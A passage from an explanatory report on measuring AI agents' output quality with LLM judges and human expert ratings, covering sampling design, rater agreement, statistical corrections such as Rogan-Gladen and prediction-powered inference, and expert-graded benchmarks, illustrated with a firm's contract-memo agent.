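Tuning had limited effects. On 3,000 new comparisons, the best large judge agreed with people 49% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice and 42% for always preferring the longer answer. The models are now old, and a contract memo differs from a chat answer, so the firm should test these settings again on its own work.

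It also needs separate labels for that test. If it tried many prompts on the 200 memos and kept the best one, that prompt's score would be partly luck. It can tune prompts on the 40 trial memos, but only by comparing a few. At 80% agreement, the standard error on 40 memos is about 6 percentage points, so most differences between prompts would be noise.

### Drawing the 200 memos

Running the checks and the judge on every memo gives the best chance of finding rare failures. If 10 of the 2,000 memos advise cancelling a contract that the firm can't replace, a random sample of 200 will miss all 10 about a third of the time.

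The human sample still has to be random, because lawyers who pick memos themselves may choose short or striking ones. But a simple random sample can contain too few risky cases. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 memos concern a supplier the firm has no alternative to. A simple random sample of 200 would include about 20 of them. Instead, the firm draws 80 at random from this group and 120 at random from the other 1,800. If the group's true pass rate is 60%, this reduces the 95% margin of error for that group from about 21 percentage points to about 11.

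The firm must then weight the results. Suppose the lawyers pass 108 of the 120 ordinary memos (90%) and 48 of the 80 risky ones (60%). The raw pass rate is 156 out of 200, or 78%. That is too low, because risky memos make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of all memos. Each ordinary memo in the sample stands for 1,800 / 120 = 15 memos, and each risky one for 200 / 80 = 2.5:

weighted pass rate = (108 × 15 + 48 × 2.5) / 2,000 = 1,740 / 2,000 = 87%

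Estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity must use the same weights to describe all 2,000 memos. Oversampling risky cases widens the margin of error on the overall pass rate only slightly, to about 4.9 points from 4.7 for a simple random sample.

### Collecting the ratings and comparing the lawyers

Three lawyers rate each memo independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. If they saw it first, they might copy it, which would inflate their agreement with the judge. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) raises this problem for crowdworkers who receive LLM suggestions, since others may then use their labels as the standard for testing the same LLMs.

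The lawyers' assignments must also overlap. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) gave each evaluator a separate set of 170 pairs of texts. This covered more pairs, but the researchers could not calculate how often two evaluators agreed on the same pair. The firm can avoid this by dividing the memos among the 20 possible groups of three that six lawyers can form. Each group rates four risky memos and six ordinary ones, so each lawyer rates 100 memos and any two lawyers share 40.

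Plans like this can fail if raters drop out. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in second-language teaching, aimed for at least three raters per item but reached that on only 60% of items. It recommends releasing items in batches and finishing each batch before starting the next.

The firm should compare the lawyers' ratings with one another before comparing them with the judge's. It can use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also allows for more than two raters and for missing ratings. If alpha is close to 0, the lawyers share no clear standard for the judge to match, and the firm should revise the rubric.

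A moderate alpha may be enough for some purposes. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) tested an agent system with reviewers who reached an alpha of 0.443 on 21 sessions in which they all scored the same three systems. Some reviewers gave higher scores than others, but they agreed strongly on which systems were better. Ratings like these can be used to rank two versions of the contract agent, but they are less reliable for deciding whether 87% of its memos are sound, because that figure depends on how strict the lawyers are.

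### More ratings per memo or more memos

Rating 200 memos three times each takes 600 ratings. The same effort could cover 600 memos once or 100 memos six times. The right choice depends on whether the firm wants a reliable verdict on each memo or a precise average over all of them.

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing, uses the Spearman–Brown formula to plan its ratings. If r is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same item, the reliability of the average of k ratings is:

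reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In an earlier set of 11,075 drawings, r was 0.39 for creativity. If the lawyers' ratings had the same r, the three designs would compare as follows:

| Design | Reliability of a memo's average rating | Margin of error on the overall average, with the first design set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 memos, 1 rating each | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 200 memos, 3 ratings each | 0.66 | 1.33 |
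| 100 memos, 6 ratings each | 0.79 | 1.72 |

A firm that wants only the average should rate more memos, once each. With one rating per memo, though, it can't measure agreement or tell which memos are doubtful. Three ratings per memo are a compromise, but they still show little about how many qualified lawyers would accept each answer. The firm should also estimate r from its own trial memos, since r may be different for legal advice than for drawings.

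The table assumes that rating errors are independent, which is false if one strict lawyer rates many memos. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on a dataset of conversations rated for safety and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. Adding memos does not average out the strictness of the same three lawyers, which is another reason to use six.

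### Whether the judge may replace a lawyer

Measuring the judge's agreement with the lawyers doesn't establish how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the human raters as the standard. They leave out one rater at a time and check whether the judge or that rater agrees more closely with the others. The test needs at least three raters, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

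Clara, one of the six lawyers, rated 100 memos, and two colleagues also rated each one. For each memo, the firm counts how many of the two colleagues agree with the judge and how many agree with Clara. Suppose the judge does at least as well as Clara on 84 memos, and Clara does at least as well as the judge on 88. These figures add up to more than 100 because 72 memos are ties, which count for both.

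Clara is slightly closer to her colleagues, but the test gives the judge an allowance, ε, because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The judge's 0.84 therefore has to be significantly more than 0.88 − 0.20 = 0.68. A paired t-test shows that it is (p ≈ 0.002), so the judge wins against Clara. The firm repeats the comparison for each lawyer and corrects for running six tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the lawyers.

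With ε at 0.1, the judge would not win against Clara (p ≈ 0.13), so the result depends on the size of the allowance. The allowance is largest for experts because they are the most expensive to replace, but a wrong verdict may also do the most damage in their work. A firm that worries more about bad contracts than about lawyers' time should choose a smaller ε before it sees the results.

The researchers tested six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, a set of rated news summaries. When they tested SummEval's four criteria separately, Mistral passed on factual consistency. People had given 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and Mistral's scores were similarly lopsided. If the lawyers pass 87% of memos, a judge that passes nearly every memo could succeed on the test for the same reason. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend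 testing each criterion separately, and they offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

The test follows individual raters, which is difficult when many people each rate only a few items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human ratings for each, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If the lawyers' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56. The judge passes if at least 95% of the resamples stay within the limit.

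Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs passed the test. The number rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompt. One image dataset had gold labels, so the researchers could check the test's decisions against them. The test passed eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the human raters, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence for the test on tasks with a correct answer, but weaker evidence for tasks without one, such as legal advice.

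In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. When they simulated two groups of raters with different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed. If most of the firm's lawyers put price first, a judge that ignores security of supply could therefore replace one of them, and the minority's view would carry even less weight. Where each view matters, the researchers recommend running the test within each group.

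### Correcting, escalating and repeating

Even a judge that passes its own check can be biased, so its raw pass rate needs correcting. If the judge passes 92% of all 2,000 memos, but its pass rate on the weighted sample is 6 points higher than the lawyers', subtracting those 6 points gives an estimate of 86%. Prediction-powered inference makes this kind of correction and gives a margin of error.

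The correction improves the total but does not show which memos are wrong. For decisions about single memos, the firm can run the judge three times on each and send those with split verdicts to a lawyer. Suppose the verdicts agree on 1,700 memos and split on 300. Lawyers review the 300, in addition to the 200 in the sample, and their decisions replace the judge's. The lawyers will disagree about some of these memos too. If they disagree about how much the firm should pay for a safer supplier, the purchasing director has to decide.

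A judge can be consistent and still wrong, as with the reply about the second floor. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in a small model that scores whether a text supports a claim. It gave claims with a marked error a median score of 0.986, and error-free claims 0.995. If the judge is wrong about 5% of the 1,700 memos on which its verdicts agree, that is 85 wrong verdicts, and reviewing only the other 300 memos will not find them.

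Lawyers must therefore review a random sample of the confident verdicts as well. The 200 memos already include many, because the firm drew them without looking at the judge's confidence. Even if lawyers check 150 confident verdicts drawn at random and find no error, the true error rate could be as high as about 2%, or 34 of the 1,700. The 300 split cases can't replace this sample, because they are the hard ones and would make the judge look worse than it is on the rest.

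These error rates apply only to the agent, judge and mix of tasks on which they were measured. A new version of the agent may make mistakes that the judge misses, and a new judge has its own error rates. The task can also make a large difference. Omar and colleagues found that every judge they tried passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set about persuasion. According to Anthropic, the video-editing company Descript has people recalibrate its LLM graders periodically.

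A change in the mix of tasks can alter the result even if the agent and the judge stay the same. If memos about irreplaceable suppliers rose from 10% to 30% of the total, and the pass rates stayed at 60% for those memos and 90% for the rest, the overall pass rate would fall from 87% to 81%. The firm could calculate this by reweighting the old sample. It would need new ratings if the memos within either group had changed, for example because a new plant had started sending contracts in another language.

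## Statistical theory: correcting automated scores with human ratings

Subtracting the judge's average error, as the manufacturer did for its 2,000 memos, is one of several ways to correct a judge's pass rate. The methods differ in what they assume about the judge, how precise the result is, and whether labels collected for one agent can be reused for another. Most of the theory treats each output as either acceptable or unacceptable and assumes the human label is correct.

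### The bias of a raw score

Suppose the manufacturer is choosing between two new contract agents, and its lawyers would accept 60% of the first agent's memos. On that agent, the LLM judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Of every 100 memos, it passes 54 of the 60 acceptable ones and 12 of the 40 unacceptable ones, so it reports a pass rate of 66%. If θ is the true share of acceptable memos and p is the share the judge passes, then:

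p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ) = 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.66

Running the judge on more memos makes the 66% more precise but brings it no closer to 60%. The direction of the bias depends on the agent's true score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge with these same error rates. The judge overrates any system whose true score is below 75% and underrates any system above that, because at 75% the wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out. In the paper's simulation with 1,000 judged outputs, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true score, except at a few values of the true score.

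Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J = (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.60

The firm has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled sample because they can't be calculated from the judge's output alone. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes this point for judges that compare pairs of outputs, where the comparisons alone cannot separate an output's quality from the judge's bias toward certain kinds of presentation. An evaluator needs either some trusted labels or a design that separates the two.

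Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of 3 percentage points in p becomes 5 points when J is 0.6 and 30 points when J is 0.1.

### Comparing two agents

The second agent also produces acceptable memos 60% of the time, but it writes more persuasively, so the judge catches only half of the bad ones (specificity falls to 0.50, while sensitivity stays at 0.90). The judge passes 74 of every 100 memos, 54 acceptable and 20 bad, and the second agent seems to lead by 8 points.

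If the firm has labelled only the first agent's memos, it might use that agent's error rates for both. The second agent's corrected score would then be (0.74 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.73, and its false lead would grow from 8 points to 13. Using the second agent's own error rates would give (0.74 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.40 = 0.60.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula for this error. If Δ is the judge's rate on the second agent minus its rate on the first, and J comes from the first agent, then:

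false lead = (θ × Δsensitivity − (1 − θ) × Δspecificity) / J = (0 + 0.40 × 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.13

Fiedler simulated two systems with a true gap of 5 points and a judge whose J on the weaker one was 0.3. The shared correction became more biased as the difference between the judge's J on the two systems grew. At a difference of 0.3, it was further from the true gap than the raw scores, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap less often.

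Fiedler then tested the methods on real answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and said whether it led to the correct answer. In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points better:

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead, in points (95% interval) | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
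|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |

Anyone who saw only the second row would confidently conclude that the better model was much worse. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence but made the intervals too wide to use. Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

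The other subjects were less extreme but not reassuring. In mathematics, the two models were almost tied, and the difference in J could have been chance. Yet the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. In law, the raw Mistral scores gave almost exactly the right difference, but only by luck. The judge passed 72% of one model's answers and 70% of the other's, when 33% and 31% were correct.

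MMLU-Pro has an answer key, so doubtful labels cannot explain these failures. An evaluation of contract memos would have the same problems, and the lawyers rating them would also disagree with each other. The test used single answers from small models, so the errors may be larger or smaller for agents.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge's scores can be biased by up to 15 points in either direction even if it agrees with the human labels 85% of the time. Without further assumptions, the raw scores are certain to rank two agents correctly only if the agents differ by more than 30 points.

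### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction works backwards from the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's average error directly and subtracts it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. For a pass rate, the estimate is:

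PPI = (judge's average on the unlabelled outputs) − (average of judge score minus human score on the labelled outputs)

The first term is precise but biased. The second, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, estimates the bias.

Suppose the lawyers rate 200 of the first agent's memos, drawn at random, and accept 128 of them (64%), while the judge passes 138 of the same memos (69%). The judge passes 66% of a very large number of other memos. The estimated acceptance rate is 0.66 − (0.69 − 0.64) = 0.61. The sample happened to contain more good memos than usual, which made the lawyers' 64% too high, and the correction removes most of that error.

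The method assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy, but it does assume that the labelled memos are a random sample from the same source as the others, and that the firm fixed the judge's model and prompt without using those 200 labels. The rectifier is also specific to each agent. On the second agent the judge's average error is 14 points, so subtracting the first agent's 6 points would give 68% instead of 60%.

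With n human labels and N outputs that only the judge has scored, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √( variance of (judge − human) / n + variance of judge / N )

The second part becomes negligible when N is very large. The margin from the human ratings alone would be 1.96 × √(variance of human / n), so PPI helps only if the differences between judge and human vary less than the human labels do. PPI therefore narrows the margin for the first agent, where the differences have a variance of 0.176 and the human labels 0.240, but not for the second, where both variances are 0.240.

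With a worse judge, PPI can be less precise than the human ratings by themselves. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight, λ, on the judge's scores:

PPI++ = human average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled outputs − judge's average on the labelled outputs)

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. The estimate's variance is smallest when λ equals the covariance of the judge and human scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores and then by 1 + n/N. For the first agent, this λ is 0.64 when N is very large, so the estimate is 0.64 + 0.64 × (0.66 − 0.69) = 0.62. The judge passed 69% of the labelled memos and 66% of the others, which suggests that the sample was a little easy, so PPI++ lowers the lawyers' 64% by part of the difference. In practice, the firm estimates λ from its data.

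The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels:

ρ² = θ(1 − θ) × J² / (p(1 − p)) = 0.24 × 0.36 / 0.2244 = 0.385

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²) = 200 / 0.615 = 325

The 200 human labels are therefore worth about 325, which means that the firm would need 325 human ratings to get the same precision without a judge. If the judge had scored only 1,800 other memos, they would be worth 306. The methods compare as follows when the automated sample is very large and each agent has 200 labels of its own:

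| Method | First agent: labels' worth (margin of error) | Second agent: labels' worth (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings only | 200 (6.8 points) | 200 (6.8 points) |
| Rogan-Gladen | 125 (8.6 points) | 50 (13.6 points) |
| PPI | 272 (5.8 points) | 200 (6.8 points) |
| PPI++ | 325 (5.3 points) | 250 (6.1 points) |

These gains are useful but modest. If the two agents work on separate random batches of contracts, the margin of error on the difference between them is 8.1 points with PPI++ and 9.6 without a judge. A real lead of 5 points would probably go undetected either way.

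PPI++ was also the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, but it still failed on the biology case. With Mistral Large as the judge and the same number of labels as in the last row of the biology table, it estimated that Gemma 3 was ahead by 14.2 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 19.5. Gemma 3 was in fact ahead, but by only 4.8 points, which is outside the interval. This is probably because PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions when the judge is poor, so any chance difference between those questions and the rest affects the estimate.

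*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied PPI++ to product search at Amazon to estimate the share of the top four results that were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give on their own. Using only 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same result, as the formula predicts, because the term n/N has little effect once the number of judged queries (N) is 100 times the number of human-labelled ones (n).

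In a live system, 100 human labels and 8,400 automated judgments were enough to rank three versions of a search engine, and an experiment on customers confirmed the order. Before correction, the automated scores were too high for all three versions and could not separate them. This is better evidence than a simulation, but it is only one case, and the relevance of a search result is easier to judge than the quality of a two-page memo.

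### Why the judge rarely doubles the data

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any correction of this kind could achieve. They first prove that, for yes/no scores, no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. (An unbiased method is one whose errors average out to zero over repeated samples.) The subtitle of their paper gives the main result: "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data". It holds under these conditions:

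- The human label and the judge's score are both yes or no.
- The labelled outputs are a simple random sample, drawn independently from the same population as the outputs that only the judge scores.
- The estimation method is unbiased and treats the scores as a black box, without modelling how they depend on the task.
- The judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds. In symbols, 0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ θ.

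Then ρ² is at most 0.5, and n human labels combined with the judge's scores give at most the precision of 2n human labels alone, however many outputs the judge scores. The last condition means that the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the agent. For example, if an agent fails on 10% of its memos and the judge is wrong about 12%, the judge makes more errors than there are failures to find.

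The theorem does not cover the first contract agent, because the judge agrees with the lawyers on 82% of the agent's memos, while only 60% of the memos are acceptable. For such cases, Dorner and colleagues derive a looser limit for PPI. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the agent, the labels can be worth at most 2/ε times their number. Here ε is 0.18 / 0.40 = 0.45, so the limit is 4.4 times. The actual gain is 1.6 times.

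The same judge becomes less useful as the agent improves. Suppose 90% of the agent's memos are now acceptable, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Agreement is then 88%, the theorem applies, and combining the 200 human labels with the judge's scores gives only about as much precision as 264 human labels alone.

Agreement alone is a poor guide to the gain. A judge that passed 90% of this improved agent's memos at random would agree with the lawyers 82% of the time, the same rate as the real judge on the first agent. Its average score would also be correct, but its scores would add no information, so the estimate would be no more precise than one from the 200 labels alone.

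Larger gains are possible where checking an output is much easier than producing it. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the first agent were both 0.95, the 200 labels would give as precise an estimate as about 1,020 labels without a judge. Giving the judge the contract clauses or letting it run code could bring its accuracy closer to that level. Sampling separately from different groups of outputs can also help a little, although Dorner and colleagues found that doing this with a judge rarely gained more than a factor of two over sampling the same groups without one.

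In their experiments, the gain stayed below two on MT-Bench and in nearly every comparison on MMLU, an older version of the multiple-choice test. With yes/no scores, the only exceptions came from strong judges grading Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Replacing the yes/no score with the judge's probability that an answer was correct always helped, but the gain stayed below two for the strongest models. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem doesn't depend on them. It also applies to a newer judge, unless that judge has become better at grading than the newer agents are at their work.

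### Confidence intervals and the choice of what to label

Rogan-Gladen was the least precise method in the comparison, but Lee and colleagues recommend it over PPI when the labelled outputs and the new ones differ in quality.

Suppose the firm labelled an older batch of memos, 80% of which were acceptable, and wants to reuse those labels for the first agent, whose true rate is 60%. The judge's error rates are the same on both. The judge passed 78% of the old batch, which is 2 points too low. PPI adds those 2 points to the judge's 66% pass rate for the first agent and gives an estimate of 68%. Rogan-Gladen takes only the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the old batch and gives the correct 60%.

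This advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying constant. Lee and colleagues argue that they often will, because the evaluator uses the same judge and prompt throughout. In Fiedler's biology test, however, the assumption failed badly when the outputs came from a different model. The assumption is more plausible for the same agent on a harder batch of contracts than for a new agent, but an unfamiliar type of contract could still change the judge's errors. The firm can check this only by labelling some of the new outputs, which removes part of the saving.

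Lee and colleagues also supply a confidence interval for the corrected score. If m₀ is the number of labelled outputs that people found unacceptable and m₁ the number they found acceptable, its variance is approximately:

( p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ) / J²

The three terms represent uncertainty about the judge's pass rate, its specificity and its sensitivity. More automated grading reduces only the first. For small samples, the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate each error rate, so that 10 correct verdicts out of 10 don't imply a perfect judge.

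Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chat answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of repeated trials, but they were wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

The variance formula also indicates which outputs to label. When the judge is fairly accurate, the best ratio is roughly:

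m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √( (1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity) )

For the first agent this ratio is 0.515 × 1.73 = 0.89, or 94 unacceptable memos and 106 acceptable ones. A random sample of 200 would contain about 80 unacceptable and 120 acceptable memos. The better split reduces the margin of error only from 8.6 points to 8.4, and the firm can't know which memos are unacceptable until lawyers have rated them. It would have to rate about 235 memos to find 94 unacceptable ones, and it would do better to use all 235 ratings. The rule is more useful when the firm already has rated memos and only has to choose which ones to run through a new judge.

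Lee and colleagues also work out when their correction is more precise than using the same human ratings directly. With very large samples, the condition is:

θ(1 − θ) ≥ ( (1 − θ) × specificity(1 − specificity) + θ × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity) ) / J²

For the first agent, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.38, so the lawyers' 200 ratings are better on their own. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another test of chat answers, GPT-4.1-mini met it. In large samples, PPI++ with the best λ never does worse than the human ratings alone, so it is the safer choice whenever the firm has a random labelled sample from the agent it is evaluating.

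### Few labels, uneven judges and adaptive sampling

With only 20 or 30 human labels, an unbiased estimate can vary so much that a slightly biased one is closer to the truth on average. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept some bias to reduce this variance. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the failure rate, judge sensitivity and judge specificity that make the observed counts most probable. These are four counts from the labelled outputs, one for each pairing of human and judge verdicts, and the counts of judge passes and failures among the remaining outputs.

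The constraint keeps the judge's sensitivity and specificity within ranges that the human labels make plausible. If the judge passed 108 of 120 acceptable memos and failed 56 of 80 unacceptable ones, sensitivity would have to lie between about 0.86 and 0.92 and specificity between about 0.64 and 0.75. These are 75% intervals, so each will exclude the true rate about a quarter of the time, which causes the bias. The ranges are wider when there are fewer labels.

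The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that first groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few labels. A lower average error is attractive for a quick internal decision, but a firm that has to defend its margin of error may prefer an unbiased method.

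A judge can also be good on some outputs and useless on others. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the predictions rise with the true value in one half of the data and fall with it in the other half. The two patterns cancel, so PPI++ sets λ to 0 and gains nothing from the predictions. Using the predictions only in the first half reduces the variance, and the estimate remains unbiased because the same filter applies to labelled and unlabelled data.

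For a less extreme case, suppose the judge has its usual error rates on English-language contracts, which make up half the total, but passes 66% of the others at random. With PPI++, 200 human labels would be worth about 221. If the judge's scores were used only for the English-language contracts, the same 200 labels would be worth about 247. Xu and Sun's method uses the labelled data to learn where the predictions are informative. Two hundred labels may be too few to find a complicated boundary, and a firm that already suspects the judge's reliability depends on the contract's language could define the filter in advance.

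All the methods so far need a labelled sample whose selection did not depend on earlier ratings. Public leaderboards often break this rule because they use earlier votes to choose which pair of models to compare next. The newest method, from Sargent, Sun and colleagues' *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (November 2026), handles this case by weighting each human vote by one divided by the probability that the platform would choose that pair at that moment. A vote on a pair with a 5% chance of selection counts ten times as much as one on a pair with a 50% chance. The weights of 15 for ordinary memos and 2.5 for risky ones follow the same principle, except that the firm fixed them in advance.

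Without such weights, the pairs that the platform shows most often dominate the ranking. Rankings usually rest on a simple model in which each system has one score, and the difference between two systems' scores determines how often one beats the other. If that model is only approximately right, two platforms with the same users and systems could produce different rankings, and collecting more votes would not remove the difference.

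The method also gives the judge a separate λ for each pair, so it can rely on the judge where the judge predicts people's votes well. Sargent and colleagues prove that a platform with an imperfect judge must keep some random sampling, because it can't measure the judge's errors on a pair it has stopped showing to people. In synthetic tests, the better use of votes cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. Leaderboards need such improvements because their rankings can be very uncertain. In October 2026, the votes on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a public ranking site, were consistent with the top model ranking anywhere from 1 to 29.

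A firm that sends doubtful memos to its lawyers for rating faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It can include the lawyers' ratings in the overall estimate if every memo had some chance of being selected and the firm recorded that chance.

### What to report with a corrected score

Fiedler proposes seven rules for reporting. Applied to the contract agents, they ask the firm to state:

1. whether the score is raw or corrected, and by which method;
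2. whether it describes one agent or the difference between two;
3. how many human labels it used, which agent's memos they came from, and why any sharing between agents is justified;
4. a confidence interval and the sources of uncertainty it includes, keeping the two agents' results paired if both worked on the same contracts;
5. the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval;
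6. for a comparison, the difference in J between the agents, with an interval;
7. a weaker conclusion if J is low or differs between the agents.

The sixth rule has to be applied together with the fifth. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 on one agent, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the other, so J is 0.60 for both. If both agents have a true pass rate of 60% and the firm corrects both scores with the first agent's error rates, it will report 60% for the first and 93% for the second, a false lead of 33 points. Fiedler describes a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing labels, and this example shows why sensitivity and specificity have to be reported separately.

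### What the correction estimates when no true label exists

If lawyers could defensibly pass or fail the same memo, there is no true label for the formulas to recover. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed protocol settles their disagreements, and they leave a fuller treatment to future work. Under that assumption, the corrected score still estimates the result the firm would have obtained by having a defined group of lawyers rate every memo under the same instructions and combining their ratings by a stated rule.

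The rule for combining the lawyers' ratings can determine the result. Suppose the lawyers split on every memo as the ten did in the earlier example, where six voted "unsound" when forced to choose but eight would accept "sound". The agent's pass rate would be 0% under a majority vote, but 100% if a memo counted as sound when at least half the lawyers would accept that rating. PPI would estimate either figure correctly, with a narrow interval.

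PPI works with any numerical human score, so the firm can score each memo by the share of lawyers who would accept the verdict "sound" (80% for these memos) instead of reducing it to one verdict. The corrected average then estimates the chance that a randomly chosen lawyer from the group would accept that verdict for a randomly chosen memo. If the firm assigns lawyers at random, one rating per memo is enough to estimate this chance without bias.

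The choice of group matters as much as the rule. The usual confidence interval accounts for the random sampling of memos but treats the firm's six lawyers as fixed. To generalize to all procurement lawyers, the firm would need to sample lawyers as well as memos and include the variation between lawyers in the margin of error.

The correction also reproduces any mistake the group shares. If all six lawyers fail to notice that a memo leaves out some contracts, but the judge catches the omissions, the judge will appear too strict, and PPI will wrongly raise the agent's pass rate.

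## Experiments in which experts grade open-ended work

All of these corrections take human ratings as their standard. In several recent experiments, experts graded realistic professional work, and researchers recorded how often the experts agreed with one another and with an automated grader. Most of these experiments tested single responses from a model without tools.

### 413 executive decisions

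Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, gave six language models 413 tasks of the kind a European executive might face. The tasks came from 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management, and were based on cases the experts had worked on. In one task, the head of a German grocery chain must choose between opening 300 stores in northern Italy, entering a joint venture there, and investing at home with a small Italian pilot. The model must answer with a one-page memo to the supervisory board. This resembles the contract agent's work, except that the models had no tools or files, only the text of the question.

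Two experts in the relevant field graded every answer independently, without knowing which model had written it. The grading took more than 4,000 hours and used three instruments:

- A rubric with five qualities, each scored from 1 to 5: domain knowledge, fit with local rules and customs, reasoning, communication, and actionability.
- A checklist of 5 to 10 requirements from the question's author, each of which the grader marked as met, partly met or missed.
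- A ranking of all the answers by preference.

An answer counted as solving a task if its average rubric score was at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the checklist. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks, and the worst, Mistral Large, solved 18.4%. For 33 tasks, the question's author also wrote an answer, and two other experts graded it blind alongside the models' answers. These human answers passed 92.4% of the time and came first in 74% of the rankings. Fable 5 solved 39.4% of the same tasks.

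The comparison with people is not quite fair to the models because the human authors wrote the checklists and so, unlike the models, knew what the graders would look for. The rankings are better evidence of a gap between people and models, although the graders also had the checklist when they ranked the work.

An automated difficulty test also lowered the models' scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered each proposed question, and a Gemini model graded the answer against the checklist. The researchers accepted a question only if Haiku met 60% of the checklist or less, averaged over five runs. Authors revised the question, the checklist or both until the question was accepted, which took about 30 attempts on average. An author could therefore get a question accepted by making the checklist more demanding without making the decision harder. The grocery question asks for one page, but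 its checklist has eight items, including investment figures for each of five years, broken down by component. For these reasons, the solve rates are a poor guide to how models do on ordinary executive work.

The researchers work for an AI company, Sovrano AI. They screened the experts through CVs and interviews, but paid them a stipend based on early-career salaries, so many of the experts may not have been senior executives.

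### Agreement on single answers and on whole systems

When two experts ranked the same six answers, Kendall's tau between their rankings was 0.34, which means they put about ten of the 15 pairs of answers in the same order. Tau was 0.35 for the rankings implied by their rubric scores and 0.43 for those implied by their checklists.

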